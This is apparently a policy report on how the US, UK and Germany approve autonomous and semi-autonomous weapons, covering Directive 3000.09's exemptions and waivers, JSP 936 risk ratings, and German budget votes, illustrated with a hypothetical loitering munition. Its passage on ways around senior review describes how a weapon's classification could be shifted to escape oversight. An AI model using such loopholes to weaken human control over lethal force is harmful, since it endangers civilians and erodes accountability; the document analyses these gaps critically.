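### When a target group scatters

Approving ten targets with one keystroke can also be reasonable. A commander who orders an attack on a column of tanks doesn't normally approve each tank, and US policy lets an operator select a "specific target group" rather than individual targets. Just Security infers from the repeated word "particular" in the directive's examples that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but notes that the department doesn't say how narrowly a group must be defined.

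This matters for the brigade whose drones reach a tank formation 20 minutes after scouts spotted it, when the tanks have scattered. While the tanks were close together, it was clear which ones belonged to the group. At 30 kilometers an hour, a tank can travel ten kilometers in 20 minutes, so they could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometers. A drone that finds a lone tank in that circle can recognize its model but usually can't tell whether it was part of the formation, and under the directive, a model alone is not a specific group.

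The case for letting the drones continue is that the commander still wants those tanks destroyed, and the tanks shouldn't gain protection by driving apart. In an empty desert with no other armor nearby, any tank the drones find is very probably one of the originals. The case against, according to Just Security, is that the search arguably breaks the chain of human judgment behind the original choice. If the drones then attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the first target would be responsible.

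A requirement can narrow the question before the department answers it. It could make the selection expire after two minutes, by which time the tanks could have spread over only about three square kilometers. It could allow attacks only on vehicles that a sensor has tracked continuously since the operator selected them. It could also require the drones to send back a picture and request a new selection if the formation has broken up, though this needs a working communications link. A limit on the number of attacks is weaker. If the operator counted eight tanks, a cap of eight would prevent a ninth strike, but all eight strikes could still hit the wrong tanks.

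Testers can check any of these rules by having vehicles start in formation, separate and mix with other vehicles. Without such a rule, the supplier's engineers will decide how long the vehicles count as a group when they choose how the software searches. Their choice may also turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

### ATLAS: a new paragraph in the notice

In 2019, the US Army showed how easily a policy phrase can be used in place of a function. That February, it published a notice to industry about the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), a project to use machine learning to help ground combat vehicle crews find and identify targets. The Army wanted vehicles to acquire, identify and engage (attack) targets at least three times faster than crews could by hand. Press reports presented the project as a step toward tanks that kill on their own.

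The Army then reworded the notice, adding a paragraph to state that Directive 3000.09 still applied, that the notice did not signal a change of policy, and that the department would check the project's uses of AI against its legal and ethical standards. Army officials explained that the software would find targets and help aim, but a soldier would still decide whether to fire.

The rewording corrected a real omission, since a company reading the first version could have missed the policy. But the directive had applied to ATLAS all along, so the rewording created no new duty. It also didn't specify anything the system had to do. It set no minimum time for the soldier's decision and required no particular display or record of what the soldier had seen. If the design already required a person to fire the weapon, the rewording didn't change that.

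The speed goal deserved more attention than the missing citation. Suppose a crew takes 12 seconds to attack a target by hand and spends four of them deciding whether to shoot. An attack three times as fast takes four seconds, so the crew can keep its full decision time only if finding, identifying and aiming take no time. The notice could have protected the decision by requiring the software to speed up the search and aiming, and by excluding the crew's decision time from the speed goal.

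The Army later developed an ATLAS prototype. It is unclear whether the system ever reached a vehicle in regular service, so there is no public combat record to compare with the 2019 wording.

### Whether the standard should be flexible

The United States has kept its standard vague on purpose. In a 2016 statement, which Just Security summarizes, its mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of human judgment depends on a weapon's operating environment. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a wave of incoming missiles over open water, where a mistake is unlikely to hit a civilian. An operator whose munition is searching a busy road may have more time, but a mistake there is more likely to hit one. A rule that required a person to approve every target might protect people on the road but leave the crew too little time to save the ship. It could also encourage the ten-munition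 arrangement, in which an operator formally approves every target without checking any of them.

The Coons-Reed bill partly reflects this argument and evidently allows for the possibility that more supervision might not always mean more safety. It would exempt a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the defense secretary found it safer and more reliable for its task than supervised alternatives and notified the congressional defense committees, and none of them objected within 30 days.

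Critics answer that nobody can be shown to have broken a standard with no agreed definition. Two officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same munition. Outsiders can't learn the standard from past decisions either, because DefenseScoop reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. The meaning may also shift with the people in charge. Hegseth wrote in his AI strategy memo of January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who takes that seriously could lower the "appropriate" level without changing the directive's wording.

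Blame is also a concern. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to fears of civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". A flexible standard makes the lack of a clear decision-maker more likely if each person involved can reasonably believe that the important judgment belonged to someone else.

The argument for flexibility is strong for a policy that has to cover ships, drones and air defenses, but much weaker for a requirement that covers one munition. By the time a service writes that requirement, it knows roughly how fast the weapon will fly, how far its sensors reach and where units mean to use it, and it can set different limits for a desert and a town. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts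 of these weapons that don't use AI, and for working with the department's chief AI officer on similar requirements for the department's ethical principles. But no rule in section 1.2 obliges a service to specify how many seconds an operator will have.

The committee's list of functions wouldn't close that gap by itself, since the operator could have a screen, an abort button and a complete record and still have only 1.2 seconds per target. Kelly's bill comes closer because it would give the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation 18 months to publish testing standards, including benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". A minimum decision time could be one of those benchmarks. But Liang notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the director's office's funding by two-thirds.

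## Getting an autonomous weapon approved in the United States

After a US military service writes its requirement for a weapon, it still needs permission to build it. The milestone decision authority gives this permission for most weapons. Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review for some autonomous weapons. Three top defense officials must agree before formal development begins, and three must agree again before any unit receives the weapon.

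The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy when the department rewrote the directive, has made this point in response to the common belief that US policy requires a "human in the loop". The directive does not contain that phrase. It is department policy, not law. The deputy secretary of defense approved the current edition in January 2023, and a later edition can replace it.

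### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by laser or wire. The directive therefore does not cover every weapon that acts on its own, since a mine explodes without anyone choosing the individual victim.

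In its original form, the hypothetical munition that loses its link arguably fell under the directive's exclusion for hand-guided munitions, because an operator steered it by radio all the way to the target. Once the supplier adds software that can finish the attack without the operator, the directive applies, even if the software only follows the vehicle the operator marked. The directive also applies to a cheap first-person-view drone once someone adds a guidance module. A program manager who thinks of the module as a minor accessory could easily miss this.

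Every weapon within the scope must meet the design rules, go through realistic testing and receive a legal review, and the service must certify that its operators are trained. These requirements are the same for semi-autonomous and autonomous munitions, but only some weapons need the senior review.

### Four exemptions

Paragraph 1.2.d lists the weapons that skip senior review.

| Exempt weapon | Conditions | Example |
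|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | It has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon | A munition that follows only the vehicle an operator marked |
| Operator-supervised weapon that defends people | It attacks only equipment, in local defense of a staffed installation or a crewed platform, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew can stop it |
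| Operator-supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles | It attacks only equipment, and the vehicles or vessels are deployed on operations | An interceptor that protects a robotic patrol boat |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic autonomous weapon | It attacks only equipment and follows the department's policy on non-lethal weapons | A jammer that picks out drones and disrupts their radios |

The defensive exemptions are meant for situations such as a ship's crew having only seconds to stop a wave of missiles. Requiring three officials to approve each such weapon might seem excessive, since navies have used similar ones for decades and the targets are usually other machines. The exemptions are narrower than the word "defensive" suggests, because the weapon may select only equipment as targets. A gun that guards a base can be exempt if it selects incoming drones, but it needs senior review if it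 selects attacking soldiers. An exempt weapon can still kill people, since an enemy aircraft counts as equipment even with a pilot inside.

Both defensive exemptions also require that an operator be able to intervene, so a munition designed to attack after losing its link to the operator cannot qualify unless it has another link. So an army could not exempt the searching version of the invented munition just by calling it base defense.

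The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is the looser of the two because its text does not mention local defense, or fast or numerous attacks. If missile trucks along a coast threatened a navy's robotic boats, the navy could argue that a weapon that hunts for the trucks defends the boats. The exemption sets no maximum distance, so an official reviewing such a claim would have to decide whether the mission is defense or an ordinary strike. One practical test is whether the weapon responds to an attack in progress or searches for something that might attack later.

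### The flow chart and who fills it in

The directive includes a flow chart that reduces these paragraphs to yes-or-no questions. A weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process if an earlier senior approval already covers it, if it is intended only for semi-autonomous use, if it is an operator-supervised weapon that defends people against fast or numerous attacks, if it defends uncrewed vehicles, or if it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. Any other weapon goes to senior review. If the officials refuse approval, the chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system."

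The service that wants the weapon is the first to judge whether it needs senior review. The directive requires the services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to submit weapons that need approval, but it assigns no outside office to look for weapons they did not submit. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group can advise whether a weapon needs review, but only when the organization buying it asks. The group's members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The individual services have no seats, so the group's advice is more independent than a service's own judgment.

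The main safeguard against exempting a weapon for convenience is a written record. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must ensure that department guidance requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt from review, before formal development and again before fielding, on every acquisition pathway. The directive doesn't specify who signs or checks the record. A single line stating "semi-autonomous, review not required" would satisfy the wording but give an auditor nothing to check. To be useful, the record should name the exemption, list every mode in the software and attach the instructions that operators will receive.

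### What the officials must verify

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering as an approver. Any one of the three approvers can block the weapon at either stage. The general counsel coordinates on its legality, and the director of operational test and evaluation has a representative in the working group, but neither has a vote.

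The vice chairman may be reviewing a weapon that he or she pushed for, because the same officer leads the council that ranks the military's shared problems and helps lead the board that links those problems to funding. The two under secretaries provide some balance.

Section 4 lists seven things the officials must verify at each review. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
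|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the functions they need | Demonstrations with the real controls, training and procedures show that people can exercise it |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits, or makes the weapon stop or ask | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for the risk to them | No separate item |
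| Failure and tampering | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and somebody monitors changes in the environment, the data and the use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct faults |
| Operators | No separate item | Training and procedures are available, and the controls are easy to understand |
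| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethical principles | The weapon's use of AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

Officials judge a design and a set of plans at the first review, and a finished product at the second. The second review doesn't require them to separately recheck two of the most important subjects from the first, whether the weapon stays within its time and area limits and what risk it poses to bystanders. The directive's general rules still require the finished weapon to stay within those limits. But if engineers changed the search software after the first review, the weapon could pass the second without anyone at that level asking how the change affected them. An official can close this gap by demanding results on both subjects as part of the testing requirement.

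The list also sets no passing score for tests. Testing must assess the weapon's performance in a way consistent with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. The officials decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable, and the directive does not require them to write down a number.

The timing of the reviews depends partly on when formal development starts. For the largest programs, it starts at Milestone B. For others, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the phase in which engineers mature the technology. By then much of the design is settled, so a refusal would be expensive. The working group can help because a service may ask it for advice well before making the formal request.

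Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use by any acquisition route, including a prototyping project. The definition excludes only tests, exercises and experiments. If a service gives 20 prototypes to a unit in combat and permits it to fire them at the enemy, it has fielded them, and the second review applies even if the service calls the project a prototype effort.

Section 4 sets no deadline for the officials to decide, so they don't have to approve a weapon before they understand it. But this also means a program manager can't plan around a decision date, and one with a contract waiting has a reason to prefer a reading of the flow chart that leads to an exemption.

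### The munition under review

The version that aborts after losing its link is the simplest to approve. As long as operators choose every target, the army records that the weapon is exempt as semi-autonomous and proceeds with its ordinary tests and approvals. Those tests must still cover where the armed munition comes down after an abort.

The version that continues toward the marked vehicle is also exempt, but only while it is following that vehicle. If the software may resume an attack after losing sight of the target, the record should explain how it recognizes the original vehicle, and testers would have to send out a different vehicle and see whether the munition attacks it.

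The version that searches for a replacement needs both senior reviews because it is autonomous and lethal, its purpose is attack, and nobody can supervise it once the link has failed. Suppose the army proposes to let it search within 300 meters of the marked point for up to 30 seconds and attack only listed types of armored vehicle. At 50 meters a second, the munition can fly 1.5 kilometers in that time, enough to cross the circle more than twice.

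For the first review, the army would have to show how the software enforces those limits and how it estimates the munition's position when satellite navigation fails. The officials would want to see the on-screen warning, shown to the operator before launch, that the munition may attack a vehicle nobody has marked. They would also need to know where commanders plan to use the munition, because the risk to non-targets depends on what else is likely to be inside the circle. There may be nothing else there in open desert, but on a road into a town, buses and ambulances could come into view during the 30 seconds, and the army would have to rely on software to tell them from armored vehicles.

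Before fielding, trained operators would have to demonstrate that they understand what they are authorizing, since promises about the screen would no longer be enough. Testers would have to report how the munition behaved around enemy-style jammers and decoys. The army would also need a way to learn that field conditions had changed, for instance if the enemy had begun driving captured vehicles of a listed type.

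The request should describe the software, mission, environment, targets and expected countermeasures precisely, because these details define what the officials have approved. If any of them changes substantially, the approval may no longer cover the weapon, and a new review may be required. An army that asks for permission to attack "armored vehicles in contested environments" may gain flexibility later, but it gives the officials less reason to believe that anyone has considered the specific place where the weapon will be used.

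A supplier might offer all three responses in a menu. If the army intends crews to use the search option even occasionally, the whole weapon needs senior review, because the requirement explicitly covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

### Ways around senior review

If the army orders crews never to select the search option, whether the munition still needs review depends on how one reads two parts of the directive. Paragraph 1.2.d exempts a semi-autonomous weapon "without any modes of operation" intended to function autonomously. A strict reader could argue that the munition doesn't qualify, because the engineers who wrote the search mode intended it to function autonomously. The army would prefer the wording of the flow chart, where the test is whether the weapon "is only intended to be used" in a semi-autonomous way, because this makes its order more important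 than the software.

According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone operates as a semi-autonomous weapon because its operator must make the final decision on each target. If a military service adopts that rule, it can record that the drone is exempt from senior review. If the service lets the drone choose and strike targets while the operator watches, the drone is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it needs senior review because it is used to attack rather than defend. The service might be able to move the drone from one class to the other without changing the aircraft.

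The Switchblade 600's classification depends more on its settings. A setting that let it switch from the target its operator had selected to another would make it autonomous, and an inspector could at least look for that setting in the software. With the Altius, the inspector would have to find out whether crews follow the manual.

There is a good argument for classifying weapons by intended use. Many ordinary homing missiles could strike the wrong target if a crew fired them carelessly, so a rule based only on technical capability would send much of the existing arsenal to three senior officials. They would then have less time to review weapons that search for targets on their own. But a service can declare a limited use and still keep the weapon's full capability. Commanders need specific approval to use a weapon outside its exemption, and this rule works only if someone notices the change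 in use. Such changes are easiest to notice when the software keeps a log and the autonomous mode is locked with a code the unit does not have.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Under paragraph 4.2, the request must come from one of the three under secretaries involved or the vice chairman, so a service that wants a waiver must first persuade one of these four officials. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the weapon to return for review once the emergency is over.

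The waiver covers only the two approvals and the evidence in section 4. The design rules, the testing duties in section 3 and the services' duty to conduct legal reviews remain in force, but senior officials no longer have to confirm this work before the weapon reaches units. If the tests are unfinished, the service is still breaking a rule, but that no longer stops it from delivering the weapon.

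A base under nightly drone attack may need help within days, but an operator-supervised weapon that shoots at drones is already exempt from review. A waiver for urgency is therefore most useful for weapons that attack away from a defended site, that target people, or that nobody can supervise, which are also the weapons that most need an outside check. A deputy secretary could reduce the danger by limiting a waiver to one unit, one area and 90 days, but paragraph 4.2 does not require these limits.

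Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned since 2012 for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, objects to the review procedure itself, not only the waiver, because officials can still approve such a weapon if the evidence is good enough. The directive's supporters can reply that it also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which forces use far more often and which a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not affect. Neither side can cite a public record of what the reviews have prevented.

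### What Congress and the public can find out

The Pentagon has not published a list of weapons it has reviewed, approved or exempted by waiver. In 2023 it was preparing Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

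That silence has several possible explanations. The department may have held reviews in secret, perhaps to avoid revealing to an enemy what a weapon can do. It may have held very few, because the services bought only weapons that were clearly exempt. Or the services may have described capable weapons in ways that kept them out of review. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct, so there is little public evidence for either the complaint that senior review slows weapons down or the claim that it makes them safer.

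Congress has given itself a better view through the annual defense acts, as Basumallik and colleagues describe:

- The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and to explain the change.
- The act for 2025 requires annual reports, through the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons under the directive, including any that received a waiver.
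- Section 1061 of the act for 2026 requires written notice within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, but the Pentagon may add a classified annex.

The 2026 duty is the most useful because the committees learn of a waiver while they can still object. With the annual reports alone, they might have learned of it many months after the weapon entered combat. But Congress still learns of the waiver after the deputy secretary has granted it, and has no power under this section to stop it. An unclassified notice to a committee is also not necessarily public.

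Basumallik and colleagues point out that section 1061 does not clearly require the Pentagon to notify the committees when a waiver is extended. If the deputy secretary grants a six-month waiver on March 1, the committees must hear about it by March 31, but they might not hear about an extension in September. A waiver from an earlier year might also not appear in the next annual report. They propose requiring the Pentagon to report extensions and give regular updates on waivers that have no end date.

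A larger gap is that none of the three duties, as Basumallik and colleagues describe them, requires the Pentagon to report when a service classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous, which means it needs no waiver. The committees could learn of every waiver without hearing about an Altius-type drone whose class depends on one line in a manual. They could ask for the written exemption records, which should already exist if the services follow the department's guidance.

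### The rules in December 2026

The January 2023 edition of the directive still appears to be the latest public text, although NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, required an update by September 3. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished an update without releasing it. If it changed the directive, the act for 2024 entitles the defense committees to a briefing, but the public might not hear of the change. A program manager preparing a request should therefore ask the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which receives these requests, whether the 2023 edition still applies.

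The White House memorandum does not specify what should happen to the exemptions, the senior review or the waiver. It requires the update to respect the chain of command and to follow the memorandum's general policy, parts of which could pull the directive in different directions. One part calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official in a hurry could put a review by three senior officials in that category. Another requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. (The memorandum's rules for suppliers are a separate matter of contracts.)

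The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". It does not use the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. If the new edition adopted controllability as its main test, the invented munition's approval would depend on how reviewers interpreted that definition. A strict reviewer would reject the munition because nobody can monitor or correct it while it searches without a link. A lenient reviewer could argue that the army takes corrective action by fixing the software before the next launch, although that would not help people inside the current search area.

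The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI with the military chain of command instead of outside regulators. The directive already works largely this way, since everyone who approves a weapon belongs to the Defense Department. But the senior review at least takes the decision away from the service that wants the weapon. If the update gave that decision to commanders or the services, accountability would stay inside the chain of command, but an independent check would be lost.

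Both chambers of Congress have drafted their own rules in the 2027 defense bill. The House committee's version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying who authorized, supervised and could end each use of force. For a searching munition, this would mean identifying both the person who permitted the search and the person who marked the first vehicle, which could help an investigator.

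The Senate committee's version goes further. According to Liang, it would turn the directive's existing review into law, set testing criteria and create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It would also ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Once the review was law, a defense secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive. The near-miss records could also help future reviewers, because casualty figures would not show that a munition had locked on to a bus and then broken off.

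The Senate draft does not address the existing waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the waiver would survive. If the law required senior approval without mentioning exceptions, Pentagon lawyers might conclude that the deputy secretary could no longer grant one. In a war, that could delay a weapon that forces badly need. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write the directive into law while still allowing some waivers, or let the provisions expire after one or two years so that it has to review them. Congress could sensibly fix in law who must approve a weapon and who must be told about exceptions, and leave the technical evidence to a directive that officials can revise as the software changes.

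Neither version appears to have become law, and the delay has had little to do with autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 to 212. It also reports that the Senate committee approved its own bill by 18 to 9, but a July 14 vote to move toward debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats in both chambers opposed the legislation over the war with Iran. The House also attached a bill on voter identification, which Senate Republican leaders have said they lack the votes to pass.

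The last action listed in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is another motion, on July 27, to take up the Senate bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, which summarizes the separate funding bill, still refers to the policy act by its Senate bill number. A late finish would be normal, since the Congressional Research Service calculates that these acts have become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, which begins on October 1. But if the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse, along with its provisions on autonomous weapons.

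## Getting an autonomous weapon approved in the United Kingdom and Germany

The US procedure requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons and exempts others by category. The British defense ministry rates each AI project by risk, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. In Germany, a parliamentary committee votes on expensive purchases before the government signs the contract. Legal review is a separate step in both Britain and Germany.

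### Who is accountable in Britain

The British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). They apply to defense projects that use AI, from personnel software to weapons, starting when someone first identifies AI as a possible solution and ending when the equipment is scrapped. JSP 936 describes AI loosely, as machines doing tasks that normally need human intelligence, and leaves teams to judge borderline software. A team could argue that JSP 936 doesn't cover a missile that picks targets by fixed rules, as an older design like Brimstone may do. The US directive would cover that missile because its scope depends on what a weapon does, not how its software works.

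Each of the ministry's main organizations, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, must appoint a responsible AI senior officer. Anyone in charge of a medium- or high-risk project must tell this officer about it. Each year, the organization's board must send a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. When a weapon passes from its developers to the forces that will use it, the receiving organization's officer must understand and accept the risk.

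According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the officers' first year, they make sure that procedures exist and that serious problems reach somebody senior, but they do not test or certify systems. Responsibility for a munition's training data or abort command has to be traced within the individual project. JSP 936 requires each project's governance chain to identify the people who vouched for them. Under the same policy, the operator is not solely responsible for what an AI system does.

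### How the risk rating determines the approver

A project team must assess ethical risk at the start, and again whenever a change in the project could alter the risk. The team gives the risk one of five ratings, based on the impact and likelihood of a possible harm.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
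| Major | A body for the whole ministry, such as its requirements or investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organization running the project, which may delegate the decision |

(The layout of the official table leaves slight doubt about whether "severe" belongs in the top row.)

The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if all the planned controls work as intended. Suppose the British Army wanted the invented munition that searches for a new target after losing its link. Without limits, the Army might rate its risk critical. With a 300-meter search area, a 30-second time limit and a list of permitted vehicle types, the team might rate the remaining risk moderate, and the Army could then approve its own weapon. But the moderate rating depends partly on the area limit, which jamming of satellite navigation could make unreliable.

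The ratings take safeguards into account because almost any weapon is extremely dangerous without them, and ministers could not examine every weapon. But this means the team's confidence in a safeguard can determine who gets to question it. An approver can address this by asking for two ratings, one with the safeguards and one without, and for the test results that justify the difference.

JSP 936 gives "special attention" to AI used in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force. The team must refer such a project to the ministry's AI policy unit if the risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. On a plain reading, a project does not need ownership at that level just because it is a weapon.

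The British rules are stricter than the American ones in two respects. The semi-autonomous munition that follows only a marked vehicle does not need the US senior review, but in Britain it needs a risk rating if it uses AI. The British team must also analyze how every mode and level of autonomy affects people. If the munition let crews choose among three lost-link responses, the team would have to analyze the search mode even if the Army ordered crews never to select it.

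JSP 936 lets a team depart from a requirement that its application can't meet, as long as the team assesses and manages the added risk. The section on this "tailoring" doesn't name an official who must agree, define an emergency or set an end date, and JSP 936 has no equivalent of the US deputy secretary's waiver. The cover note calls the whole document an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells organizations that fall short to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. British departures from the rules may be spread across many project files, rather than made in a single signed decision like a US waiver.

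If severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, the directive requires the organization to halt development or deployment until it can manage the risk. A system in service that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

### What a British project has to document

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory duties and "should" for recommended practice. The table lists the duties that matter most for a weapon.

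| Stage | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Include steps for meeting the ministry's ethical principles | Keep plans under version control and define how to agree changes and waivers |
| Requirements | Analyze the hazards that AI introduces and describe the operating context | State how tests will demonstrate each requirement |
| Data | Keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, and record where it came from | Collect the verification data separately if possible |
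| Model | Supply the information that others need to judge the risk of using the model | Include assumptions, known errors and weaknesses in that information, and justify design choices in writing |
| Verification | Demonstrate performance across the intended conditions and at their edges, and safe behavior outside them | Give evidence of how much of those conditions the tests covered |
| Use | Monitor the system's performance and its surroundings | Have an expert check outputs that support risky decisions |

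For projects with a major or higher risk, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology.

These records have to make up for the difficulty of tracing a requirement to the part of a machine-learning system that fulfills it. In ordinary software, the rule "break off after 15 seconds" can be a few lines of code that a reviewer reads. But a rule such as "attack only armored vehicles" may depend on millions of numbers that the software learned from pictures, and no reviewer can find the ones that exclude ambulances. JSP 936 acknowledges that teams often can't trace requirements in machine-learning systems, so they must instead show that the training method and the data together achieve what the requirement intended.

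The directive also requires measures that constrain a system's behavior, which may be limits on space, time or function. It gives no numbers, so the Army would still have to choose the 300 meters and the 30 seconds.

### What the ministry means by human involvement

The British standard is "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". For every agreed context of use, JSP 936 requires the project to explain where humans are involved and who is ultimately accountable. If the context changes, the explanation must be examined again. JSP 936 does not require a person to approve each target.

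For the searching munition, the explanation might read: "The commander sets the area and time limits, the operator marks the first vehicle, and nobody approves a second one." Whether this is meaningful control is harder to judge because *Laying the Groundwork* describes human involvement as running from development through assurance to use. A team could argue that people exercised control months before the attack, when they chose the training data and tested the limits.

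Computer Weekly reported that the campaign group Drone Wars UK called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That criticism is fair from anyone who sees only the ministry's wording. A reviewer inside the ministry can at least demand the written explanation and compare it with the operator's screen, training and available time, which outsiders can't do without access to the project's file.

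The policy may also be changing. In February 2026 defense minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that AI could improve several stages of the targeting cycle while complying with British law (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence*, 2026). By early June, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, ministers were reconsidering whether people must always choose targets, and some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but also an "ability to take the human out of the loop when required".

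The people in charge have changed since then. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that over the summer John Healey resigned as defense secretary, Dan Jarvis and then Wes Streeting succeeded him, and Andy Burnham became prime minister. A team relying on Carns's remark to plan a weapon would need to confirm that the policy had changed. JSP 936 is also due for review at least every two years, and the November 2024 edition turned two last month.

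### Evidence that the British rules are working

*Laying the Groundwork* lists 17 organizations, including the three armed services, that have appointed a responsible AI senior officer. Over half of the ministry's organizations have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and several have changed their internal policies to fit JSP 936. The report describes the overall effort as being at a "formative stage". In its statement, every organization raised the shortage of qualified people, which the report calls the most significant challenge.

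This is evidence that the ministry has set up the offices, but little evidence of whether they stop bad weapons. The findings come from the organizations' own statements. The report doesn't give the number of projects at each risk rating or describe any weapon that was rejected or sent back for changes. It ends with a call for the ministry to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published text doesn't list them.

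A 2025 inquiry by the House of Commons Defence Committee found that AI expertise had limited influence on decisions about what to buy, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). A team without an expert may accept a supplier's claim that an area limit works, rate the likelihood of harm as low, and keep the approval within its own organization.

Faster procurement adds to the difficulty. CSIS reports that since April 2026, a fast-track process for software, AI and off-the-shelf products has aimed to award contracts in three months. The boards issue assurance statements annually, so an organization could start and finish a purchase between two statements. The check would then depend on the project's own assessment and on whoever approved it.

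Ratings also need to be checked against what happens in combat. Overton (2026), writing for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticizes the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If that is right, the ministry has no good way to find out whether a team was correct to score such harm as unlikely.

*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and more transparency about how Britain uses military AI. JSP 936 already makes much of the testing compulsory on paper, so a new rule would add the most if it limited tailoring or let someone outside the project see the results.

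### Germany: a vote before the contract

In Germany, the budget committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, must approve armed forces contracts worth more than €25 million before the government signs them. This lets members attach conditions while the supplier still has a reason to accept them.

In the year the committee approved the Arrow air defense system, the defense ministry had sent it 40 of these submissions, for contracts worth over €26 billion, according to the ministry's *Haushaltsausschuss genehmigt Beschaffungs- und Entwicklungsprojekte in Höhe von über 4,4 Milliarden Euro*. On November 4, 2026, the committee released nearly €1.5 billion for six projects, as hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026) reports. The projects included weapons for the Heron TP drone. Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026) notes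 that a seventh item, the SPIKE-ER2 missile, dropped out.

A price threshold for senior approval can miss small purchases of dangerous equipment. The British rules address this by allowing a project with high ethical risk to be sent to senior officials even if it costs too little to need their approval otherwise.

### The Helsing and Stark munitions

The German army needed loitering munitions for its 45th Panzer Brigade, which it is stationing in Lithuania to deter Russia. Calibre Defence reported in 2025 that the force had no strike drones. That April it bought small numbers of two German models, reportedly the HX-2 from Helsing and the Virtus from Stark, to test by the end of the year.

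On February 25, 2026, the budget committee approved the first large orders. The figures below come from Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*, except for the average cost, which was calculated by division.

| | Helsing HX-2 | Stark Virtus |
|---|---|---|
| First order | About €270 million | About €270 million |
| Munitions | 4,300 | 2,200 |
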